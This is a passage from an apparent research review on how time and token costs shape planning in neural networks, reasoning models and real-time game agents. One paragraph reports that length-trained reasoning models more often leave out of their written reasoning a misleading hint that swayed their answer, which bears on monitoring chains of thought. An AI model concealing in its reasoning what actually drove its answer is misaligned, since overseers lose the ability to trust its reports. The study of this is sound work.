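*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the price per step with a target. At each step the network has some probability of stopping, which gives an overall probability pₙ of stopping at step n. The loss is

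Σ pₙLₙ + β KL(p ‖ g),

where Lₙ is the error of the answer at step n, g is a target distribution of stopping times, and KL measures how far the network's distribution departs from the target. The target assumes the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 20%, the target averages five steps. A network that always stops after one step then has a penalty of 1.61β, while one that averages ten steps, with a constant 10% chance of stopping, has a penalty of only 0.37β. PonderNet can therefore penalise a network for thinking too little as well as too much. On a test of whether a list contained an odd number of ones, it worked with a wide range of targets, but it failed when the target averaged close to one step. Graves's method was much more sensitive to its price on the same test.

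### A clock that keeps running

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) made thinking use up part of each episode's fixed time, rather than adding a penalty to the loss. Their network had to find a hidden goal in a maze on a 4 × 4 grid, where moving off one edge led back in on the opposite side. Each time it reached the goal, it earned a reward and restarted from a random square, with the goal and walls unchanged. Each episode lasted 20 seconds and used a new maze.

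The network had 100 recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next. At each step it could either move in one of four directions, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which took 120. To imagine a route, it chose up to eight moves according to its current preferences and used a learned model of the maze to predict where they would lead. It then received the list of imagined moves and a signal showing whether they reached where it expected the goal to be.

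An imagined route gave the network no new information about the maze, since its input already included its own position and all the walls. The maze also didn't change while the network imagined a route. The only drawback was that less time remained for moving.

Imagining one route takes as long as 120/400 = 0.3 moves, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. If it saves either one move or none, it must save the move more than 30% of the time.

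Jensen and colleagues trained five copies of the network on 8 million episodes. About 270 million combinations of maze and goal were possible, so most of the test mazes were new. After training, the networks simulated routes on about 30% of their steps, sometimes several in a row. They did so more often when the goal was far away and at the start of a trial, just after they had landed on a new square.

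An early version of the study, which Jensen and colleagues released in 2023, gives the average number of rewards per episode:

| Condition | Rewards per episode |
|---|---|
| Network chooses when to imagine routes | 7.54 |
| Same number of imagined routes, at random times | 6.75 |
| No imagined routes | 6.54 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how many moves each imagined route saves. If 30% of steps are imagined routes, a 20-second episode fits about 19 imagined routes and 44 moves, or 2.5 imagined routes and 5.9 moves per reward. Without imagined routes, the network makes 50 moves per episode, or 7.6 per reward. Each imagined route therefore saves about 0.7 moves, more than twice the break-even value.

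The true benefit of imagining routes may be smaller than measured, because the researchers tested performance without imagined routes by blocking them in networks that had trained with them. A network trained without them might have learned to choose better moves on its own. The result for random timing doesn't depend on that comparison, since those networks imagined just as many routes. It suggests that most of the benefit came from thinking at the right moments.

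### Do people think at the same moments?

The researchers also gave the task to 94 people, paying a bonus of a fifth of a cent each time they reached the goal. To estimate thinking time, they measured how long each person took to respond when the best route was marked on the screen, and allowed for this delay when the person had to find the route alone. Like the networks, people thought longer when the goal was far away and before the first move of a trial.

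The network only weakly predicted how long people thought before individual moves. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of imagining a route in the same situation was 0.186, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, which was still above chance. The network reproduces the broad pattern of when people think, but predicts little about thinking time on particular moves beyond what distance explains.

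In another comparison, 49 people who played in mazes with ordinary edges thought less and earned more than people whose mazes wrapped around. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people make worse first guesses in the unfamiliar wrap-around mazes. This fits the metareasoning rule, because thinking can improve a decision more when the first guess is poor.

The rule also predicts that people and animals should be less selective when thinking doesn't delay their rewards. Jensen and colleagues analysed recordings from rats in a similar maze, where the animals had to wait 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward was available. They detected no relationship between how long the rats spent at the previous reward site and the distance to the next goal. The researchers think this may be because the rats could plan during the wait with little added delay, though the rats spent some of that time eating.

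### How an imagined route changes the next move

To test how planning helped the network, Jensen and colleagues made it simulate a fixed number of routes just after it first found the goal, then counted the moves it took to return there. The more routes it simulated, the fewer moves it needed, up to at least 15 routes. But simulating 15 routes takes as long as 4.5 moves, so most of that improvement would not have been worth the time.

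When the researchers withheld the results of the imagined routes, the extra steps helped much less. The maze network's improvement therefore comes mostly from the content of the routes it imagines, whereas a Sokoban network can improve its plan while pacing in circles, with no new input.

The network became more likely to take an imagined route's first move if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. It also learned roughly when to stop imagining routes, without being given a stopping rule. It was about 10 percentage points more likely to imagine another route after a failure than after a success.

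In the 2023 version, Jensen and colleagues calculated how reinforcement learning would have altered the network's activations after each imagined route, then measured how closely the actual change matched. The average was 0.39 on a scale where 1 means the two changes had the same direction and 0 means their directions were unrelated. When they gave the network false information about which move it had imagined first, the average was −0.11. The network seems to learn quickly from imagined experience by changing its activations while its weights stay fixed.

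This meets much of the definition of search, since the network generates possible routes, tests whether they reach the goal and adjusts its choice. But it may not compare the routes with one another. Jensen and colleagues didn't test whether it stores several at once, and they think it more likely that each route changes the network's likely choice before it generates the next route.

The designers also built the procedure for imagining a route and set its maximum length. The network learned the model of the maze, when to use the procedure and how to respond to the result. The experiment therefore tests whether a network will use a search procedure that takes time, but not whether the lost time would stop a network from developing one itself.

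### Does more expensive thinking lead to less of it?

Jensen and colleagues also trained networks under a different timing rule, in which each imagined move took 24 milliseconds. A route then took between 24 and 192 milliseconds, so it had to save between 0.06 and 0.48 moves to make up for that time. Imagined routes still helped these networks reach the goal in fewer moves, and the networks still favoured routes that succeeded. The correlation with human thinking times fell from 0.186 to 0.099.

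This rule makes short routes take less time to imagine and long ones more, so it doesn't test what happens when imagining any route takes longer. The researchers say they chose the original ratio of 0.3 because networks trained with it imagined routes regularly. That suggests the ratio matters, but the 2023 version gives no figures for networks trained with other ratios. It is therefore still unknown whether these networks would plan less if thinking took longer. The 30% figure also partly reflects the researchers' choice of ratio.

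Jensen and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of training. At the same level of performance, networks with 60 units imagined routes more often than those with 100. All of the networks relied less on imagined routes late in training, as their immediate choices improved. Training gradually replaced computation at the moment of acting, as it did in Hex. Jensen and colleagues expect that a network of unlimited size with unlimited training would never imagine a route, because its first choice would always be right.

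### Choosing what to think about

The maze network can control when and how much it thinks, but it can only think through routes that start from its current position and follow its current preferences. Chen and colleagues trained a network that could also choose what to compute. In their main planning task, it had to travel through a tree of 11 locations, choosing between two options at a time and collecting a reward of plus or minus 1, 2, 4 or 8 points at each location. Before moving, it could query locations one at a time. Each query revealed a location's reward and connections and subtracted 0.24 points from the network's total.

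The last choice on a path shows what a good strategy has to take into account. Suppose the final two locations are equally likely to hold any of the eight rewards. Checking one of them raises the expected reward by 1.875 points, far more than the query costs. Whether to check the other depends on what the first query finds:

| First reward | Expected gain from checking the other | Worth 0.24 points? | Worth 0.6 points? |
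|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1.375 | yes | yes |
| +2 or −2 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| +4 or −4 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| +8 or −8 | 0 | no | no |

A second query would never change the choice after an 8, because the other location can't be better, or after a −8, because it can't be worse. Raising the penalty per query to 0.6 first eliminates second queries after a 4 or −4, which have the smallest positive value.

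The trained network was also selective about which locations it explored next, favouring those on paths that had already collected more points. This resembles best-first search, which, like A*, keeps extending the most promising path. The preference became stronger when Chen and colleagues made each query take more time. This is the clearest evidence in these two studies that more time-consuming queries change how a network plans, though it concerns which paths the network explored rather than how much it planned in total.

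The network's method resembled best-first search, but it often queried the same location more than once, which a program with perfect memory would not need to do. When the researchers added noise to the network's memory, it returned more selectively to locations that had turned out to lead to good rewards. The resemblance was partly built in, because the researchers didn't let the network query a location before the one leading to it, but they didn't impose its preference for promising paths.

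The network also learned to pass information back along a path. Finding a positive reward raised its preference for that location and for the one before it. Finding a negative reward lowered its preference for the location itself but hardly affected the one before, which makes some sense because the other branch from there might still be good.

A simpler task gave similar results. The network took noisy samples of the values of three snacks, with a penalty for each sample, and then had to choose the best snack. It soon stopped sampling the worst one and concentrated on the top two, where another sample was most likely to change its choice.

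These results are good evidence that a network can learn to search even when every step of the search is penalised. However, the network had no good alternative to searching. The rewards changed on every trial and it could find them only by querying, so it couldn't have memorised the right path. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people doing the same task were partly gathering information, because each reward was visible only while they looked at it. In Jensen's maze, once the network had found the goal, it had all the information it needed to choose the best move immediately. The maze was therefore a stronger test of whether a network will spend time on computation that gives it no new information.

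### Why training selects actions that earn nothing

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study how such behaviour can arise. They add "thought actions" to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A thought action earns no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged, but it changes an internal state that affects what the agent does next. It also delays later rewards, which lowers their discounted value. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9, a thought that leads to behaviour worth 0.8 is worth 0.72.

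They prove that the best possible policy never uses thought actions if all rewards are zero or positive and the agent can always reach a positive reward. If an agent thinks for several steps and then moves left, it could do better by moving left immediately. But the proof applies to policies that can assign any action to any situation. A small network may not be able to store the right response to every maze, so thinking can still help it after long training.

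Thinking can also be useful before an agent has learned the best policy. In one example, an agent stands on a line of ten squares with a goal at one end. It walks away from the goal in its first internal state and towards it in its second. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch to the second state before walking. After four rounds, it no longer switches when the goal is close, and after ten it always walks straight to the goal.

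Hanna and Corrado prove that this kind of training selects a thought only if the agent already behaves better in the internal state the thought leads to. The agent stops thinking when the improvement from another thought no longer makes up for the delay. This is the metareasoning rule again, with discounting as the penalty for delay.

This may help explain why, in the maze, the networks at first imagined routes less often than chance, and only later more often. Jensen and colleagues suggest that imagined routes only wasted time until the networks had learned both an accurate model of the maze and how to use the results. Making thinking take longer could therefore do the most damage early in training, when a network gains least from thinking, and might prevent it from learning a form of planning that would later have been worth the time. Jensen and colleagues reduced this risk by rewarding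 the network for trying a variety of actions.

Hanna and Corrado used a 5 × 5 grid to test how much existing skills matter. They first trained a network to walk to one corner after producing the symbol A and to the opposite corner after producing B. It then had to learn a new task, visiting both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. A pretrained network that could still produce the symbols learned much faster than one that couldn't. The faster network ended up producing A, walking to the first corner, producing B and walking to the second. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without the symbols.

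The researchers argue that language models are in a similar position, because pretraining gives them many skills that the right text can trigger. They asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B got 5% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when the researchers wrote the correct running totals into the prompt, and the other ten models also improved. But those totals left each model with only one addition to do. The test shows that a model can use good intermediate steps, but not that it would produce them itself.

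## Reasoning models trained to use fewer tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It can use the chain of thought to search for an answer by trying an approach, detecting a mistake and starting again.

Long reasoning is slow and costs more money because each token takes another forward pass. At 100 tokens per second, the user waits 100 seconds for 10,000 tokens. Some of this reasoning is unnecessary. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reasoning models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" Developers often respond by penalising length during training, which is the kind of time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues expected to discourage search.

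### Cutting off, penalising and setting targets

Budget forcing, introduced in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), controls the length of a model's reasoning while the model is running. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To cut the reasoning short, a program inserts this marker at a chosen limit, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far. To extend the reasoning, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it counts again and finds three.

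The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Extending its reasoning raised the number of problems it solved from 15 to 17, or from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off by the time they had blocked the end-of-reasoning marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Asking for a certain number of tokens worked badly because the model couldn't count them reliably, and when asked to use fewer steps, it wrote longer ones.

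Training can make a model more concise. A length penalty lowers the reward as the response gets longer. A length target rewards the model for coming close to a length stated in the prompt, which lets users choose how long it thinks. Developers can also cut responses off at a fixed length during training and reward only those that reach a correct answer by then.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained L1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to follow length targets. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics than the original model did with budget forcing. They explain that budget forcing often interrupts a model in the middle of its reasoning, whereas L1 had learned to fit its reasoning to the limit. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a commercial model with L1's rewards and limits of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

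### When a short wrong answer earns more

L1's reward for an exact length target is

C − α|T − n|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the target, n is the number of tokens written and α is 0.0003. Suppose that the target is 500 tokens and the model makes three attempts. A correct answer of 800 tokens earns 0.91, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns −0.05. A wrong answer of exactly 500 tokens earns 0, so it beats the long correct one.

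With this α, a correct answer that misses its target length by more than 3,333 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. Aggarwal and Welleck used targets of 100 to 4,000 tokens and cut training answers off at about 4,000, so a miss that large was possible only for targets below about 700.

Other rewards avoid the problem. When the prompt sets a maximum length, L1's reward is C × (0.5 + α(T − n)), with the part in brackets kept between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer always earns 0. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested another reward, from the developers of the Kimi models, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. The reward compares each answer with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, a correct answer gains half a point for being the shortest and loses half a point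 for being the longest. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but never gains any for being short.

| Attempt | Tokens | Exact target | Maximum length | Compared with other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| Correct | 4,000 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a penalty that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones can lower accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point and each token loses α points, writing m fewer tokens raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than αm. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model was trained with a penalty of 0.005 per token, its average answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shrank from 78 to 29 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The shorter answers reduced the average penalty by 0.245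 points and the average reward for correctness by only 0.183 points, so by these figures the penalty was large enough to give the less accurate model a higher total reward.

A plain length penalty also causes trouble on problems that the model never solves. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so the model learns to write shorter wrong answers.

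In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) set the length target for each problem to the length of the shortest correct attempt, or to the average length if no attempt is correct. When they used the shortest attempt instead of the average for problems with no correct attempt, training collapsed within 100 steps. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) instead proposes a reward that penalises wrong answers for being too short, so that the model explores more when it fails.

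### Easy and hard problems

Xiang and colleagues made the length penalty depend on difficulty, by multiplying it by the share of attempts that were correct. With 16 attempts per problem, each token loses 16 times as much reward on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the original on three sets of mathematics problems:

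| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hardest) | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

After training, the model used 72% fewer tokens on the easiest set and around 40% fewer on the other two. The ratio of tokens used on the hardest 30% of problems to those used on the easiest 30% rose from 2.4 to 5.4. The model therefore learned to reserve more of its thinking for hard problems, which was the purpose of the reward.

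These results are weaker evidence on whether hard problems need long reasoning, because Xiang and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its attempts must have come close to the limit or hit it. The comparison shows that the trained model makes better use of a limited number of tokens, but not how the two models would compare without the limit.

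Yi and colleagues ran a fairer test by allowing 16,000 tokens. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model's token use fell from 11,382 to 5,288, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 53%. That is five more problems out of 30, with one attempt at each, so part of the rise may be luck. On olympiad problems, the model used 56% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Accuracy fell most on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks unlike its training problems, where it dropped from 68% to 63% with 75% fewer tokens. But accuracy rose by about two points on two other tests outside its training material.

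### Checking goes first

Xiang and colleagues also counted words and phrases typical of different kinds of reasoning, such as "verify" for checking, "wait" for backtracking and "what if" for exploring alternatives. After training, the answers averaged 49% of their original length, so a behaviour that shrank in proportion to the text would keep about 49% of its original count.

| Behaviour | Count per answer before | After | Share kept |
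|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring alternatives | 82.9 | 43.2 | 52% |
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% |
| Planning words | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Checking | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% |

Repetition fell the most in absolute count, but roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Checking and backtracking fell proportionally more than length, and exploration slightly less. Xiang and colleagues describe planning as relatively well preserved, though it declined about as much as the average. The planning count is also a poor measure of look-ahead because it includes common words such as "first" and "then".

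Yi and colleagues reached a similar result by having another language model classify every sentence. The share of text devoted to checking and correction fell by 14.1 percentage points, while exploration of alternatives fell by 3.9 and filler by 4.8. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words for checking were about half as frequent in L1's 512-token answers as in its 4,096-token ones, whereas most words for exploration were more frequent in the short answers.

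It is harder to tell whether the lost checking was useful. Yi and colleagues found that, after training, less of the text came after the first appearance of the correct answer, so some of the missing checks would only have confirmed it. But a model has no guarantee that its answer is correct, and the same checking may catch errors on other problems. *TRiMS* (2026) reports a 59% drop in reasoning steps on AIME 2024 and concludes that the lost text was mostly repetitive backtracking, because accuracy held up. That is reasonable for the average problem, but a few useful corrections could also have been lost.

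*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a related experiment, which replaced a model's earlier reasoning on programming tasks with a compact rewrite. The model checked its work at length in 11 of 18 successful attempts with the original reasoning and in none of the successful attempts with the rewrite. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the rewrite removed pointless checks or the model's record of what it was unsure about.

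### Waste or search?

Models can already reach correct answers with much less reasoning than they typically use, which is the best evidence that long reasoning is wasteful. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked a model through about 55 steps of training. By the end, the model's average answer was 6,300 tokens long, but the shortest correct answers it had produced to the same kinds of problem averaged about 900.

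*Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether training a model to reason in fewer tokens reduces the range of problems it can solve. It compared a model before and after this training on AIME 2025, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The two versions did almost equally well, whether they had one attempt or 128.

However, the shortest correct answer may be short partly because of luck. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers until one fell below a set length, and accuracy was higher with tighter limits. In one problem they examined, the short attempt used the right approach from the start, while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suspect that short answers tend to come from attempts that happened to start well. The right approach isn't known beforehand, so steps that look wasteful afterwards may have been necessary to find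 the answer.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives an example of a written-out search. The task is to make 16 from the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22. The search starts with 96 − 78 = 18. The next two steps, 22 − 11 = 11 and 18 − 11 = 7, miss the target, so the search returns to 18 and uses 22 ÷ 11 = 2 to reach 18 − 2 = 16. An edited solution would leave out the two failed steps, but a model trained only on edited solutions would have no examples of how to recover from a bad choice.

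*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a version of this for path-finding on graphs. Training on shortest paths doesn't necessarily teach a model to back out of dead ends, and the model's search can then take exponentially long. Reinforcement learning can teach efficient backtracking, because the model's own attempts include failures. The proof is about imitating perfect examples, so it doesn't apply directly to length penalties. But a strong enough penalty might have a similar effect, because long attempts that recover from a mistake could become too rare to learn from.

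Both positions may be right at different stages of training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter attempts were more likely to be correct early in training, but this link weakened as training with a length penalty continued. Larger penalties made accuracy on the training problems fall faster. The penalty seems to remove redundant text first and useful reasoning later, which fits the prediction that penalizing computation first eliminates the thinking that helps least.

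Developers can reduce the damage by being more selective about which reasoning they shorten. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) shortened reasoning only on problems the model had already mastered, which worked much better than penalising every answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) got higher accuracy by penalising the least important steps than by penalising overall length.

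A puzzle such as Blocks World, which *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes, would be a better test of how much search is lost than mathematics problems, because the number of steps a mathematics problem needs is usually unknown. In Blocks World, the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and the length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. If training models to use fewer tokens removes useful search, performance should fall most on puzzles with many blocks. None of the studies by Aggarwal, Xiang, Yi and Lewis-Lim and their colleagues included such a test.

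### Unfamiliar problems and unwritten steps

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how a tight token limit during training affects performance on unfamiliar problems. They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations, with limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens, and rewarded only correct answers. Raising the limit above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on new polynomial equations, but accuracy on a different task, evaluating expressions with mixed arithmetic operations, kept rising up to 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could write 4,096 tokens during the test, so the difference came from training.

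They found something similar in a puzzle with a fixed number of steps. A looped transformer, which reuses its layers, had to follow a chain of four jumps through a sequence of symbols. With two loops, it solved nearly all new puzzles of the kind it had trained on. On a kind left out of training, accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops. A limit that seems generous on familiar problems can therefore lead a network to learn a method that doesn't work on other kinds.

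The language models with limits of 128 and 256 tokens earned almost no reward at first. Their reward began to rise when their answers suddenly became shorter, and they ended up answering with little written reasoning. They may have learned to do the unwritten steps inside the forward pass, or to use shortcuts specific to polynomial equations. Their weaker results on the other task suggest that they relied at least partly on shortcuts.

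Lewis-Lim and colleagues give another reason to suspect that shortened reasoning leaves things out. They added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B gave the hinted answer, its reasoning ignored the hint in 6% of cases. This rose to 40% after training with length targets, with a budget of 512 tokens. But a hint can affect an answer without any multi-step reasoning, so this isn't evidence that the model had learned to plan internally. Moderate shortening usually did little harm of this kind, and even heavily shortened reasoning revealed when a model was adapting its answer to a user's opinions.

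Shorter reasoning also made answers less consistent in most of the experiments. When the model predicted diabetes from patients' records, the share of repeated answers that matched its most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, although its written reasoning still named the same main risk factor. If the model had moved the same reasoning inside the forward pass, its answers should have stayed about as consistent. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) recommends retesting models whose reasoning has been shortened for safety, false statements and performance in other languages, even if their accuracy on reasoning tests hasn't changed.

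None of these studies tested whether the missing steps had moved inside the network. They examined what the models wrote, without using probes or causal interventions to look for those steps in the activations. The closest direct evidence is Xu and colleagues' star-graph experiment, in which a small transformer learned to do only a few of its written steps internally. Most of the length-training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier models can do much more reasoning without writing it down, so they may be better able to do internally the steps that a length penalty removes.

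## Games that do not wait for the model to think

Some games keep running while a model thinks, so slow planning can hurt its play. While the model works out how to cross a road, for example, the cars keep moving, and a good plan may be out of date before the model can act on it. Developers therefore don't need to add a penalty for long reasoning, as they would if they wanted quick answers to maths problems, which stay the same however long the model takes.

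### Counting time in tokens

The games that Schneider and colleagues used advance at the end of each update interval. A model that is still reasoning at that point can continue, but it misses a turn.

Researchers often measure the interval in tokens instead of seconds, so that a faster computer doesn't change the results. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) checked this approximation on DeepSeek's models and found that running time rose almost perfectly in line with the number of tokens, by about 0.047 seconds per token.

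Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, convert tokens into simulated seconds. Suppose a model receives f screenshots per simulated second and can write B tokens between one screenshot and the next. If it writes n tokens before acting, its action takes effect after

n / (Bf)

seconds. Tang and colleagues used one screenshot per second and 64 tokens per screenshot, so 640 tokens of thought cost 10 seconds. The model never sees the screenshots from that time, only the latest one when it has finished.

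The studies allow very different amounts of time. Schneider and colleagues tested intervals of 50 to 400 tokens, and Wen and colleagues used 4,000 to 32,000. At 64 tokens per second, the game would move every 0.8 to 6 seconds in the first study and every one to eight minutes in the second.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a frog is sitting on a road, and each turn it misses carries a 5% chance that a car hits it. If the model can generate 400 tokens between turns, a 200-token thought finishes in time and the frog misses no turns. If it can generate only 50, the frog misses three turns, and its chance of being hit is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The thought is worthwhile only if it improves the frog's chances by more than that. On a square that no car can reach, missing turns adds no risk.

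*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of loss in these games. One, having to learn the game, also occurs in games that wait. The other two are missing turns and acting on old information. Extra hardware can eliminate missed turns. If each decision takes ten updates, ten copies of the network that start one update apart can supply an action at every update. But each action still responds to the game as it was ten updates earlier.

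In the worst case, the loss from old information grows in proportion to

1 − pᵏ,

where k is the number of updates that pass during the computation and p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. If p is 0.95, this is 5% after one update and 40% after ten. If the game is fully predictable, p is 1 and the loss is zero however slow the network is.

To achieve that zero loss, though, the network has to choose an action that suits the game's state when the action takes effect. A slow network in a game that keeps moving therefore needs some look-ahead just to respond to the current situation. This kind of limit can reward look-ahead while also making it harder to compute.

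### A slow model and a fast one together

Wen and colleagues built three games to test how well language models play when the game does not wait for them to think. In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a snake that grows longer with each apple it eats, and the apples soon disappear. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner. They made the games harder by requiring longer crossings in Freeway, adding obstacles in Snake and lengthening a kitchen counter that gets in the way in Overcooked.

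The experiments compared three kinds of player. The fast player, DeepSeek-V3, chose a move at every update without long reasoning. The slow player, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, thought for as long as it needed and then issued a series of moves. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. The slow model reasoned continuously, and towards the end of each interval, the fast model read the latest state of the game and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then chose a move.

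The table averages the scores for the three games. A score of 1 is the best result that any player achieved.

| Difficulty | Tokens per update | Fast model | Slow model | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
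| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The fast model did as well as AgileThinker on easy games, and given plenty of time, the slow model did slightly better than AgileThinker. AgileThinker was clearly ahead when the game was difficult and fairly fast-paced. One game of Snake shows why. The fast model went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The slow model detected the trap, but it was still thinking about the state two steps earlier and crashed into a wall. In AgileThinker, the fast model read the slow model's warning in time to head for a safer apple.

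AgileThinker uses more computation than either model alone, which may explain part of its advantage. The games were also very slow by human standards. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, updating the game every six minutes, and AgileThinker again came first in all three games.

When the slow model, R1, had to stop at a limit of 4,000 tokens per move, it averaged only 0.01, because its cut-off reasoning usually produced no useful action. Asking R1 to write a program to play the game worked well in Freeway, where the program could search all of the few possible routes. With 16,000 tokens per update, these programs scored 0.96 in Freeway but only 0.23 in Snake, which has too many possible futures to search completely.

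A slow model can also help before the game starts. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused while it thought. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. The researchers then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out alternatives in paused copies and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.19. As in Hex, computation done in advance partly replaced thinking during play, although here it changed Jev's instructions rather than its weights.

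### The same tasks with the clock stopped

Tang and colleagues' benchmark contains 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. They tested 12 models in real time. They also tested six of the models with the environment paused while the model thought, and with a token clock that advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens. The token clock is unaffected by hardware or by how quickly a company's servers respond.

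GPT-6 Astra had the best real-time result, 44%. At its high reasoning setting, it completed only 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the environment paused and 14% in real time, so it could do most of the tasks it failed in real time if it had time to think.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
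| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

More reasoning raised both models' scores when the game was paused while they thought, but lowered them when the game kept running. At high effort, their scores were already much lower under the token clock, so slow servers can't explain the whole drop in real time.

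Kimi-K3 differed under the token clock, where its success rate rose from 24% at low effort to 36% at high effort. In real time, more effort lowered Kimi's average too, from 13% to 7% over three runs. The smaller differences may be partly chance, because each task counts for two percentage points. Kimi's rise under the token clock amounts to six tasks, and Claude's fall amounts to seven. GPT-5.6 Sol's real-time results varied between 14% and 24% over three runs with the same settings.

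Tang and colleagues also varied how much time each token took, with the models at low effort. Claude completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when tokens took no time. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed between 54% and 60% at every speed, perhaps because it wrote little at low effort.

### How the models failed

To find out what went wrong in real time, Tang and colleagues gave recordings of each attempt to a judge, GPT-6 Astra, and had it choose one main cause for each failure. It labelled 2,326 failures and put 41% of them down to timing:

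- In 19% of failures, the model thought for too long. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move.
- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or the reverse. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, but it waited a second and crashed.
- In 9%, it missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises and moved on after an update had reopened one of them.

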